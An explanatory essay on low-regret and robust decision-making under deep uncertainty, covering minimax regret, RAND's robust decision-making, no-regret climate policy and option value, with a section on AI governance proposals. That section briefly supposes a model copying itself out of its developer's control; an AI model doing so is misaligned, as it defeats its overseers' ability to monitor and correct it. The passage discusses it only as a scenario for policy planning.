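# Low-regret policy under deep uncertainty about advanced AI, and the case for international cooperation

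## Regret as a comparison with the best choice in hindsight

Regret, in decision theory, is the distance between what a choice achieved and what the best available choice would have achieved, given how things turned out. To define it, take a list of policies and a list of scenarios, and write u(a, s) for the payoff of policy a if scenario s comes about. The regret of a in s is

R(a, s) = max u(a′, s) − u(a, s),

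where the maximum runs over every policy a′ on the list. The policy that does best in a scenario has zero regret there, and regret is never negative. A low-regret policy is one for which R(a, s) is small in every scenario. The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. No probability appears in the formula. It does contain a list of policies and a subtraction, and several of the objections to the rule concern one or the other.

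The word "regret" is misleading. Leonard Savage, the American statistician who originated the rule, called the quantity "loss" instead in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972; first published in 1954). He found "regret" too "charged with emotion" and thought it suggested that people always find out what they missed, which they often don't. A farmer who never learns what another crop would have yielded has the same R(a, s) as one who watches it ripen next door. Psychologists and economists study the feeling of regret and how people change their choices to avoid it, but that is a separate subject.

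Regret is also different from blame, which depends on what a person could have known. Someone who takes a good bet and loses has a large regret but may deserve no blame, while a reckless gambler who wins has zero regret. The two are easy to confuse. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) recommend Savage's rule to elected politicians because they may have to justify their decisions afterwards. That gives a politician a reason to like the rule, but it doesn't show that the resulting policy is better for anyone else.

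### Three crops and two kinds of year

A farmer must plant one of three crops before knowing whether the year will be wet or dry. The best payoff is 100 in a wet year and 60 in a dry one. A crop's regret in each kind of year is the best payoff for that year minus the crop's own payoff.

| Crop | Payoff, wet | Payoff, dry | Regret, wet | Regret, dry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
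| B | 80 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 55 | 60 | 45 | 0 | 45 |

An older rule, maximin, selects the option whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are 0 for A, 50 for B and 55 for C, so maximin selects C, whereas minimax regret selects B. A farmer who puts the chance of a dry year at 20% and maximises expected value plants A, because the expected payoffs are 80 for A, 74 for B and 56 for C.

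If p is the probability of a dry year, crop A is worth 100(1 − p) on average and crop B is worth 80(1 − p) + 50p, or 80 − 30p. The two are equal when 70p = 20, so a farmer who maximizes expected value switches from A to B when p passes 2/7, or about 29%. The same calculation for B and C gives 5/7, or about 71%. Between those values B is also the best crop on expected value, so a farmer who is sure only that p lies somewhere in that range can plant B without estimating p more precisely.

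Minimax regret and expected value differ less than they appear to. Averaging regrets by probability always gives the same ranking as averaging payoffs, because the benchmark in each scenario is the same for every crop. At a 20% chance of drought, the expected regrets are 12, 18 and 36, and A leads B by 6, as it does in expected payoff. The two rules differ because minimax regret uses only the largest regret for each crop.

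### Why Savage moved away from Wald's maximin

Abraham Wald, who built the general theory of statistical decisions, introduced maximin to statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) described the rule as minimising the largest expected loss, which is equivalent to maximising the smallest expected payoff. He said only that it seemed, in general, a reasonable solution when prior probabilities do not exist or the experimenter does not know them.

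In a 1951 article, Savage replied that Wald's rule was "ultra-pessimistic" and complained that under it no amount of relevant evidence need change what a person does. The econometrician Charles Manski quotes the article in his lecture slides, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. Savage later illustrated the point with a ladder that its owner suspects may be defective. Replacing the ladder has a payoff of −1 whether or not it is defective. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective and causes an injury. Under maximin, the owner replaces the ladder, because −1 is better than −10.

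Suppose the owner also has a free test that is wrong one time in ten. If the ladder is defective, following the test has an expected payoff of −1.9, which is worse than the −1 from replacing it, so under maximin the owner should replace the ladder whatever the test shows. A more accurate test doesn't help unless it is perfect. Under minimax regret, however, the owner should follow the test. Replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2 and using a defective one has a regret of 9, but following the test lowers the largest expected regret to 0.9.

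Manski gives a version with higher stakes, in which a health planner knows the success rate of an existing treatment and has trial results for a new one. Under maximin, the planner keeps the old treatment regardless of the trial results, as long as the new one could be worse. If the new treatment could have any success rate, minimax regret comes close to the common-sense rule of adopting whichever treatment has the better record.

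Minimax regret also differs from maximin in that it ignores disasters that no available choice affects. Suppose the farmer adds a third scenario, a locust year in which every crop yields nothing. The worst payoff of every crop is now zero, so maximin can no longer rank them. Every crop's regret in the locust year is also zero, which leaves its largest regret unchanged, and minimax regret still selects B.

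Wald seems to have had no strong preference between the two rules. According to Savage, he always stated his rule in the older form but in conversation was tentatively sympathetic to the version with regret. The two rules coincide in the problems Wald regarded as typical, because the best attainable payoff in those problems is zero in every state of the world.

### When a new option changes the choice between old ones

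Adding one more crop illustrates the main formal objection. Crop D yields 40 in a wet year and 100 in a dry one. It raises the dry-year benchmark from 60 to 100, so every other crop's regret in a dry year rises by 40.

| Crop | Regret, wet | Regret, dry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Minimax regret now selects C. Adding D made the farmer switch from B to C, even though the farmer does not plant D and the yields of B and C have not changed. Adding D could not cause this switch under maximin or expected value.

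C is also a poor choice here because planting half the field with B and half with D would yield 60 in a wet year and 75 in a dry one, better than C in both. If the field can be divided, minimax regret recommends two-thirds B and one-third D, with a regret of about 33 in either year, and the problem goes away because the farmer now plants some D. But dividing the field doesn't solve the problem in general. Savage allowed mixtures of this kind throughout and still showed that adding an option can change the recommendation even when the new recommendation doesn't include that option. Many policies also can't be divided, such as a state's decision whether to sign a treaty.

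The statistician Herman Chernoff pressed this objection in 1954. As Savage retells it, a customer who learns that the butcher has geese should not for that reason take a duck instead of a chicken. The mathematician John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares the criteria by the axioms each satisfies. One axiom requires that adding a row to the table not change the order of the existing rows. According to the essay *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz credited a discussion paper by Chernoff as the source of the axioms for his own rule.

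If C is the best of four crops, it ought to be the best of any three that include it. A rule that breaks this requirement cannot be ranking the options by how good they are. Savage accepted this objection, then pointed out what fixing the problem would require. A rule whose choices stay consistent from one list to another amounts to a single ranking of all the options. Under the sure-thing principle, a scenario where two options do equally well has no bearing on the choice between them. If the ranking also obeys this principle, the person using it has in effect assigned probabilities to the scenarios. Maximin is consistent across lists but breaks the sure-thing principle, as the locust year shows. Anyone who refuses to state probabilities therefore has to give up one of these two conditions, and a critic of minimax regret needs to say which.

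Defenders of minimax regret accept that its choices can be inconsistent across lists of options. Savage wrote that nobody he knew of claimed the rule finds the best option, only that it is a usable rule of thumb where "best" has no clear meaning. Manski lists Chernoff's objection among the arguments against minimax regret and recommends the rule anyway. He writes of choosing among undominated options that "There at most are reasonable ways", and he favours minimax regret because it keeps the planner uniformly close to the best choice without requiring a prior or concentrating on bad states as maximin does. This defence is somewhat persuasive for a planner who faces one list and has to justify only that choice.

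In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) treats dependence on the list of options as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity, or uncertainty without settled probabilities. On that reading, the farmer's switch from B to C is evidence about the farmer's state of knowledge. This explains the switch well enough, but it is less clear that it justifies it, since a person can be unsure of the odds and still think it strange to drop B because of a crop they won't buy.

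Switching between two options because a third has become available looks more natural when a group is choosing. Savage suggested also using the rule for groups whose members share the same aims but disagree about the probabilities. Each member judges how far each proposal falls short of the one they believe is best, and the group adopts the proposal whose largest shortfall is smallest. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might switch to duck once somebody mentions goose, because goose changes what one member would be giving up. Savage also called the group rule flagrantly undemocratic, since an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or twenty do.

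The practical danger for policy analysis is that whoever writes the list of options can steer the result. Adding an option changes the regrets of the others only if it beats all of them in at least one scenario, but even an infeasible option can do this. For example, listing a worldwide halt to AI development that every state obeys perfectly raises the regret of every achievable policy in the scenarios where such a halt would be ideal. Only options that someone could carry out belong on the list, and a finding of low regret is worth more if it survives a few changes to the list.

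### What the rule does with evidence about probability

Minimax regret selects B from the original three crops whether the chance of drought is 1% or 60%. At 1%, A is worth 99 on average and B is worth 79.7, so choosing B gives up 19.3. In an example Savage wrote in the early 1950s, someone offers an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, you would toss a fair coin and take the bet if it landed heads, although almost anyone at the time would have thought the bet a bad one.

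Minimax regret implicitly relies on probabilities. If the farmer can divide the field among A, B and C, the rule recommends one-seventh A and six-sevenths B, with a regret of about 17 in either year. That split also maximises expected value for someone who puts the chance of drought at 2/7, the point where A and B tie. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax solution is also the best choice for some prior distribution, which he called the least favourable one. The trouble is that the 2/7 comes from the payoff table, so nothing the farmer knows about rain can change it.

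A small difference in largest regret can also outweigh large differences elsewhere. If a fourth crop yields 81 in a wet year and 41 in a dry one, its regret is 19 in both. The rule selects it because its largest regret is one point lower than B's, even though it yields only 1 more than B in a wet year and 9 less in a dry one. No probability of drought makes this crop the best of the four. Savage counted a statistical example of the same kind as a valid objection to the rule.

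He nevertheless thought the rule defensible when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what the alternatives could lose in scenarios that common sense does not dismiss. B's 20, against 45 and 60, is roughly such a case. Someone who chooses B can tell a better-informed critic that the most he can lose is 20, and the critic can't say the same of A. Savage explained that such cases are common in statistics because observations are easy to obtain and reduce the largest regret. Where nobody can run the trial first, every option may carry a large regret, which weakens this defence. In his new preface to the 1972 edition, Savage counted minimax rules in general among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistical school that favoured them.

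The charge that minimax regret ignores evidence is therefore only partly right. The rule does use test results whose error rates are known, as the ladder and the medical trial show, but not background judgement about which scenarios are likely. Manski also cites a result of Stoye's that the rule makes no use even of trial data when patients differ along a continuous trait, such as exact blood pressure, and the planner assumes no connection between responses at one value and the next.

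A natural fix is to use whatever information about probabilities people have. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, each with a weight for how seriously to take it. For each option, one computes the expected regret under every distribution, multiplies it by that distribution's weight, and keeps the largest result. One then chooses the option for which this number is smallest. Suppose the farmer has two forecasts, one giving drought a 20% chance and the other 40%. If both have a weight of 1, the largest expected regret is 24 for A, 18 for B and 36 for C, so the farmer plants B. If the 40% forecaster has a bad record and the farmer cuts that weight to one half, A's number falls to 12 while B's stays at 18, so the farmer plants A. With a single distribution, the method is equivalent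 to maximizing expected value, and with every possible distribution at full weight, it is ordinary minimax regret. Someone still has to choose the weights, and parties who disagree about the probabilities may well disagree about the weights too.

### Payoffs on one scale, and the case of extinction

Regret is a difference between payoffs, and the rule compares these differences across scenarios, so the payoffs must all be measured on a common scale. For crops, that scale can be money. Savage conceded that people can seldom write down their payoffs very accurately, and he knew of only a few ways around the problem. Sometimes a simple quantity such as money, lives or hospital bed-days is close enough to what matters. Sometimes rough information about the payoffs is enough to find the answer. Sometimes there are only two outcomes, success and failure, which can be set at 1 and 0.

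Regret is hard to calculate when one possible outcome is human extinction. Suppose a new technology may be dangerous or harmless, and the choice is between a fast policy and a cautious one. If the technology is dangerous, the fast policy leaves a 2% chance of extinction and the cautious policy leaves 1%. If it is harmless, the cautious policy forgoes benefits worth k. If M is the badness of extinction, the fast policy has a regret of 0.01M in the dangerous scenario, and the cautious policy has a regret of k in the harmless one. Minimizing the maximum regret therefore means choosing the cautious policy whenever M is more than 100 times k, but nobody knows how to measure that ratio. Setting M to infinity doesn't solve the problem, because both policies then have a payoff of minus infinity in the dangerous scenario, and the difference between them is undefined.

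The example also shows that minimax regret ignores probability. When there are two policies and two scenarios, and each policy is best in one of them, choosing one policy outright by minimax regret gives the same result as maximizing expected value with the scenarios equally likely. Somebody who thinks the danger is only 1% likely would choose caution on expected value only if M exceeded 9,900 times k. Under minimax regret, that person would make the same choice as somebody who is nearly certain of the danger.

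Wald mentioned a way to avoid putting a price on lives. Where one kind of error may kill people and another only costs money, the decision-maker can cap the probability of the deadly error and apply the rule to the options that meet the cap. His theory still works under such limits. Someone has to choose the cap, however, and lowering it from 1% to 0.1% implies a view about how much the extra safety is worth. An explicit cap at least lets other people see and dispute that judgement.

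Others would drop the comparison and go back to maximin when the worst case is bad enough. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulation, considered this in *Maximin* (2020). He thinks the rule is generally a terrible one for regulators, because removing the worst case can cost far more than it is worth. In the crop example, choosing C over B, as maximin requires, gives up 25 in a wet year to raise the worst payoff by 5. Sunstein still finds the rule attractive in some circumstances. In some of these, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support the same choice, since a disaster can be so bad that even a small chance of it justifies the expense of preventing it. He also sees a case for maximin when regulators cannot assign probabilities at all and the worst outcome is catastrophic. Even then he hesitates if removing the danger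 would impose very high costs or eliminate very large gains, and he warns that a new technology may offer a chance of "miracles", the opposite extreme from the worst cases.

Maximin gives no weight to a possible miracle, because it considers only each policy's worst outcome. Minimax regret also counts the benefits a policy forgoes in good scenarios. The two rules agree when one policy avoids ruin and gives up only a moderate benefit: if A and B both meant starvation in a dry year, both rules would select C. They differ when the forgone benefit is enormous. A policy that blocks a cure for most diseases has a huge regret in the scenario where the technology was safe, and minimax regret compares that with the regret of the policy that risked catastrophe.

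## Robustness as acceptable results in many futures

A policy is robust in this sense if it meets a standard set in advance, such as a limit on costs, in a wide range of scenarios, even if it is best in none of them. Judging this doesn't require comparing the policy with its alternatives, as measuring regret does. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in the 1950s that people often decide this way, looking for an option that meets their requirements instead of the best one available.

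The farmer's crops show that an option can be robust without having low regret, or have low regret without being robust. Crop B yields 80 in a wet year and 50 in a dry one, so it is robust for a farmer who needs 50, although it is never the best crop. Crop C yields 55 and 60, so it is also robust, but its regret in a wet year is 45. In the locust year every crop yields nothing, so every crop has zero regret and none is robust.

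Robustness also differs from caution. Suppose the farmer needs 70 to repay a loan. Crop C, the cautious choice under maximin, falls short in both kinds of year and so guarantees default, whereas A and B earn enough in a wet year.

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, often use the word differently. They call a strategy robust if it does well compared with the alternatives over many futures, which makes low regret one form of robustness. Whether Crop C is robust depends on which definition the analyst uses.

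### Starting from the policy instead of the forecast

In the early 1980s RAND was putting a lot of effort into computer simulations of war. When Britain sent a task force to the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict how the fighting would go. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions.

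Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher, argued that even if nobody can validate a model, an analyst can use it to work out what follows from each of many sets of assumptions, as long as no single run is treated as a forecast. He developed this idea into robust decision-making (RDM) with Robert Lempert and Steven Popper.

Most policy analysis begins with a forecast and then looks for the best action given it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways this goes wrong under deep uncertainty, when the parties don't know, or don't agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how probable the outcomes are. The parties may argue about the forecast and never get to the policy, or they may settle on a policy that fails if the forecast is wrong. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts instead begin with a proposed policy and search for the futures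 in which it would fail. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

Lempert and colleagues illustrate the steps with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and it did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency reassess the plan.

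To frame the decision, managers and local constituents first discussed their goals, their options and what they did not know, including the future climate, the price of imported water and whether the agency would hit its recycling targets. The agency counted the plan as failing if supply and shortages together cost at least 20% more than the plan's best estimate.

RAND then ran the plan through a computer model under 200 different sets of assumptions. It failed in about 120 of them.

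The next step, which RDM analysts call scenario discovery, was to find out what the failures had in common. An algorithm searches the runs for a short description that covers most of the failures and few of the successes. Here it found that three of the six uncertain quantities mattered, and only in combination. The plan failed if rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. If any one of these did not happen, the plan should do reasonably well.

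The managers could now look for remedies and weigh the failures each would prevent against how hard it would be to put in place. RAND tested adaptive versions of the plan, in which the agency would check every five years whether the projected gap between supply and demand had grown past a set size, and act if it had. That change alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. Adding early investment in recycling and in storing surplus water for dry years cut them to 25, and the agency chose this version. Adopting every improvement on the list would have removed nearly all the failures but would have been harder to carry out.

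The agency therefore accepted a plan that fails in one of every eight futures tested. Most of the improvement came from the commitment to check and respond, which the model assumes the agency would keep. A real agency might miss the signal or put off the expense. The drop from 120 to 25 is also a model result reported by the people who built the model, not a record of droughts the region has survived. Still, Lempert and colleagues report that the exercise helped build support for the plan, even among ratepayers who doubted climate change. Those ratepayers could see where the old plan failed without accepting a climate forecast.

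### Four ways to score robustness

The simplest score is the number of futures in which a policy meets its standard, but it depends heavily on the standard. Suppose a season can fall anywhere between fully wet and fully dry, and yields change linearly between the two. The table gives the share of that range in which each crop yields what the farmer needs.

| Yield needed | Crop A | Crop B | Crop C |
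|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45% | 83% | 100% |
| 60 | 40% | 67% | almost 0% |
| 75 | 25% | 17% | 0% |

C is the most robust crop for a farmer who needs 55, B for one who needs 60 and A for one who needs 75, so an analyst who picks the standard may also be determining which option is most robust. The standard makes good sense when it comes from outside the analysis, such as from a loan or a city's demand for water.

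Policies can also be scored without a standard, either by their worst result in any scenario, which favours C, or by their largest regret, which favours B. Some analysts use the 90th percentile of a policy's regrets instead of the maximum, so that one unusual scenario cannot determine its score.

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts with a best estimate of the future and measures how wrong the estimate can be before a policy stops meeting its standard. Suppose the farmer needs a yield of 60 and expects a season that is 20% dry. Crop A yields enough until the season is 40% dry, so it tolerates an error of 20 percentage points. Crop B tolerates an error of about 47 points. Crop C yields only 56 in the expected season, so it fails even if the estimate is correct.

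Info-gap is useful to someone who trusts the estimate and wants to know the margin for error. It is much less useful under deep uncertainty, because a farmer with no idea whether the season will be wet or dry has no estimate to start from. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) sets info-gap aside for this reason, and also objects that it treats every uncertain factor as moving away from its estimate at the same rate.

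### How often the scores disagree

McPhail and colleagues compared ten scores on three water problems: the supply system of southern Adelaide in Australia (72 plans, 125 scenarios), the operation of Lake Como in Italy (19 policies, 28 scenarios), and flood protection on the Waas, an invented river based on part of the Rhine delta (11 plans, 3,000 scenarios). For each pair of scores, they calculated the percentage of plan pairs that both ranked in the same order, from 0% if one score reversed the other's ranking to 100% if they agreed completely.

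| Scores compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case and largest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and average result | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Largest regret and average result | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

Adelaide stands out because, as McPhail and colleagues explain, many of its plans had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario, meaning that supply fell short of demand every year. The worst-case score therefore ranked those plans equally, as it does the crops in the locust year, but their regret scores could still differ.

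Some disagreements in the study matter less than they seem to. In Adelaide, a score for how sharply a plan's results peak around their centre agreed with most other scores only about 10% of the time. But few planners would choose a plan on that score alone, because tightly clustered results can still be bad.

The comparison did not include the share of futures that meet a standard, the score closest to the Inland Empire count. But McPhail and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Herman and colleagues that compared two threshold scores with two regret scores. In that study, the choice of score could significantly change which plan ranked first, although the two regret scores tended to agree.

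Robustness scores agree most when one plan beats another in nearly every scenario, but then the planner hardly needs them. They are more likely to disagree when each plan does well in a different set of futures. Anyone who calls a policy robust should therefore say which score they used, and the claim is stronger if the policy also does well on the others.

### Who chose the futures?

The Inland Empire plan failed in 120 of 200 cases, but this does not mean it had a 60% chance of failing, because the count would have been lower if RAND had included more wet futures. A critic can therefore always say that a policy looks robust only because of the scenarios its supporters picked.

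McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, tested how much the choice of scenarios matters in a standard textbook problem, where a town gains economically by releasing pollution into a lake, but the lake can tip into a much worse state if too much builds up. They scored 4,611 pollution policies against 300 sets of scenarios. Some sets covered the possibilities evenly, some clustered around four contrasting futures, and others ran from the best conditions to the worst. Changing the kind of set often changed a policy's robustness value by more than 10%, but it usually had little effect on the ranking, so a planner would usually have picked much the same policy.

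This answers only part of the objection. All the sets came from the same ranges for the same five unknowns, such as how fast the lake cleans itself. The study therefore tested different ways of sampling an agreed range, but not what happens when people disagree about where the range should end. McPhail and colleagues cite an airport planning experiment by Kwakkel and colleagues in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one over a narrow range of future demand, but worse over a wide one.

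The same thing happens with the crops. A averages 80 and B averages 74 over seasons that are no more than 40% dry, but over the whole range A averages 50 and B averages 65.

Critics of an RDM analysis can add the futures they think are missing and check whether the policy still gives acceptable results, since extra runs take little effort. If it does, their objection is much weaker. But nobody can add a future that nobody has thought of, and people will still disagree about which unlikely futures are plausible enough to count.

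### Would broad probabilities do the same job?

A Bayesian describes uncertainty with probabilities and chooses the option with the highest expected value. On this view, robustness scores rely on probabilities without stating them. Ranking policies by the share of tested futures in which they succeed is the same as ranking them by expected value, with every tested future equally likely and a payoff of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It might be more honest to state broad probabilities and let people argue with them.

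The evidence gives this objection some support. In the 2018 comparison, the average result, which a Bayesian would use if every scenario were equally likely, agreed with largest regret at least 89% of the time. McPhail and colleagues also mention a 2007 study by Lempert and Myles Collins in which expected utility, a precautionary approach and RDM with a regret score gave similar results.

One of RDM's best-known successes doesn't settle the question either. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and Congress created a federal guarantee to bring them back. The guarantee came up for renewal in 2007. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would not compensate uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND instead varied the share of uninsured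 losses that Congress would compensate from 0 to 100%, along with 16 other quantities, over thousands of model runs. In these runs, the guarantee saved taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions, and Congress renewed it.

RAND's analysis was clearly better than one that assumed zero compensation. But a Bayesian would not have assumed zero either, and one who spread their probability over the whole range would probably have reached the same answer as RAND.

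RAND also used the runs to identify what a person would have to believe to oppose renewal. The answer depended most on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The farmer's switch from A to B at a 2/7 chance of drought is the same kind of finding. A Bayesian can calculate it too, by varying the probabilities and seeing when the recommendation changes.

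The better argument for RDM is that it helps people who disagree about the odds. If one official thinks drought unlikely and another thinks it probable, they have no single expected value to maximize, but they can still look at the same list of failures and agree on a cheap remedy. Analysts using RDM also spend much of their time improving the policy, and in the Inland Empire this mattered more than choosing among the existing plans. Some Bayesians work this way too. When the parties agree on the odds and the options are few and fixed, RDM adds very little to an ordinary expected-value calculation.

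### How far anyone has done this for AI

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues for applying this approach to AI governance. In frontier AI safety policies, developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind state which model capabilities would lead them to tighten their safeguards. These triggers are adaptive in roughly the way RDM recommends, but Mengesha objects that each developer watches mainly its own models and deals with one type of hazard at a time.

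Some of the cases that worry Mengesha cross those boundaries. A cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety procedures, or a model might copy itself out of its developer's control and then fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it was. According to Mengesha, current policies lack explicit triggers and responses for such events, so the organizations involved would first have the most important conversations during a crisis. Companies have little reason to fix this on their own, because a firm that slows down or pays for standby capacity bears the cost of a benefit that everyone shares.

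Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing the triggers that would make them act, the actions they would take and the resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company with a good plan might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and might have to post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met.

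Part of the argument comes from experiments based on climate negotiations, in which players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When the players don't know how much they need to contribute, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it to succeed. Mengesha thinks this happens because each player expects less of the others. A registry would help with that, since everyone could see what the others intend to do. But they still wouldn't know where the danger begins, so the experiments support the proposal only indirectly.

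The registry borrows RDM's practice of testing plans against many scenarios, but it is a proposal for an institution, not a measurement. No published study appears to have applied the full RDM process to an AI policy, with a simulation, a large set of futures and a count of failures. Researchers have built models of AI races and run strategy games, mostly to illustrate a danger or answer one question. Others have suggested simulations in which developers, users and regulators each follow their own rules. Free software for this kind of analysis exists.

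The hard part of applying this method to AI is building the model. The Inland Empire study could use established ways of simulating water systems. An analyst working on AI would have to specify how an agreement between states affects the speed of development, and how speed affects the chance of an accident, and nobody has good measurements of either. Running the model thousands of times would not fix this, because if every version assumes that slower development is safer, slowing down will look robust in every run. For now, anyone who calls an AI policy robust is relying on judgement, usually about a handful of written scenarios.

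A crude model could still help people find out what they disagree about. In the earlier choice between a fast policy and a cautious one, expected value depended on how likely the danger was and how bad extinction would be compared with losing the benefits. Two people who reach opposite conclusions can check whether they disagree about the likelihood or the stakes.

Adaptation, which helped the water agency so much, may also be harder in AI policy. The agency could measure its own supply and demand and had five years between checks. The most important signs of AI progress may be inside companies and governments that have reasons to keep them secret, and others may have little time to respond once they see them. An analysis that assumed prompt detection would overstate how robust an adaptive AI policy is.

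## No-regret, low-regret and option value

Policy writers often call a measure "no-regret" or "low-regret" without calculating its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available policy. The labels became common in climate policy, where governments had to decide on flood defences and power stations before they knew how far the climate would change. They usually mean that a measure is worth its cost, or at least cheap, even if the feared change never comes. That is a comparison with doing nothing, so a measure can do well on it and still have high regret, or the reverse.

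### From energy savings to sea walls

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, applied the label to emissions cuts. The glossary of its 2001 *Working Group III* report defines a no-regrets policy as one that "would generate net social benefits whether or not there is climate change". An emissions cut passes this test if its side benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner local air, at least cover its cost without counting the benefit of slower warming. For example, insulating a draughty school passes if the saving on heating pays for the work.

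When a measure appears to pay for itself but nobody has taken it, an economist may suspect that the analyst missed a cost. Sometimes the reason is instead that the person who would pay for the measure doesn't get the benefit. A landlord, for example, has little reason to pay for insulation when the tenant gets the lower bills. The IPCC used the term "no regrets potential" for the gap between what the market delivers and what would benefit society. It is also reasonable to suspect a missed cost when somebody describes an AI policy as free.

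The IPCC's *WGII AR5 Glossary* (2014), part of a volume on adapting to climate change, has an entry for "low regrets policy" instead. Such a policy brings net benefits in the current climate and in a range of future ones. This test is nearly as strict as the one for a no-regret policy, since a policy that loses money in today's climate fails it. By contrast, in *Degrees of Change*, a report on climate warming in Canada, a no-regret option reduces a risk that already exists, while a low-regret option may prove unnecessary but is cheap enough that nobody will much mind having paid for it.

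In *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009), the economist Stéphane Hallegatte described five ways to plan for an uncertain climate: no-regret measures, reversible options, safety margins in new investments, "soft" measures and shorter time horizons for decisions. In slides on the same subject, Hallegatte (2010) gave better building norms as an example of a no-regret measure, stricter land-use plans as a reversible one, and Copenhagen's drains as a safety margin.

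A strict test of reversibility is how hard the measure would be to undo. A town that bans building on a flood plain can lift the ban later, but it can't easily move a neighbourhood once people live there. A safety margin makes sense when extra capacity is much cheaper to add now than later. Suppose larger drains would cost 2 more while the street is already open, and 30 if the city had to dig it up again. The larger drains are worth building now if the chance of needing them is more than one in fifteen.

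Acting early can also go wrong. Hallegatte considered the case of Paris, assuming that better information about the city's future climate would arrive in 2025. Adapting buildings before then could waste money, but waiting could lead to higher energy costs, less comfortable buildings and large retrofitting bills. In *To Mitigate or to Adapt*, Shalizi and Lecocq favour waiting or choosing measures that don't depend on location when it is unclear where damage will occur, because a sea wall may be built in the wrong bay.

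In *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues conclude that no single method is best for every decision. They recommend choosing a method based on a project's lifetime, cost and vulnerability.

### Better than nothing and still a large regret

A policy passes a strict no-regret test if its payoff is higher than that of doing nothing in every scenario. It passes a strict low-regret test if its largest regret does not exceed a limit the analyst stated in advance.

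Suppose a coastal town doesn't know whether the sea will rise a little or a lot. It can install storm warnings, build a sea wall now, or buy the land for a wall and build only if the sea rises a lot. The table gives each policy's net benefit compared with doing nothing.

| Policy | Net benefit, small rise | Net benefit, large rise | Regret, small rise | Regret, large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
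| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 4 | 90 | 90 |
| Storm warnings | 4 | 8 | 0 | 82 | 82 |
| Sea wall now | −20 | 90 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Land now, wall if needed | −3 | 80 | 7 | 10 | 10 |

Storm warnings are the only no-regret policy, because no other policy produces a net gain in both scenarios. Their maximum regret is 82, nearly as high as that of doing nothing. Buying the land has the lowest maximum regret, but it isn't a no-regret policy, because the town loses 3 if the sea barely rises.

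Which policies count as low-regret also depends on the limit. If the town accepts a regret of 10, only the land purchase counts, and if it accepts 25, the sea wall does too. Calling a policy low-regret without giving the limit leaves out the part of the test that people are most likely to dispute.

A town could both install the warnings and buy the land. If the benefits are additive, the two together bring a benefit of 1 in the mild scenario and 88 in the severe one, so the package passes the no-regret test even though the land purchase alone fails it. A useless measure could pass the same way if it cost little enough. It is therefore important to test each recommendation on a list separately.

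### Paying to keep a choice open

The case for buying the land depends on being able to decide later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit calculations undervalue this ability when one of the choices is irreversible.

In a simple example, a government must decide whether to flood a valley for a dam worth 60. The undisturbed valley is equally likely to be worth 100, because it contains rare species, or 0, because it contains nothing special. Its average value is 50, so a planner who compares 60 with 50 builds the dam. But if a survey would show within a year whether the species are there, and a year's delay would lose electricity worth 5, the planner does better to wait. Waiting yields 100 if the species are there and 55 if they aren't, an average of 77.5, compared with 60 from building now.

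If the planner waited and then had to decide without the survey, the best result would be 55, from building a year late. The other 22.5 comes from being able to act on what the survey finds. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the planner here maximises the average.

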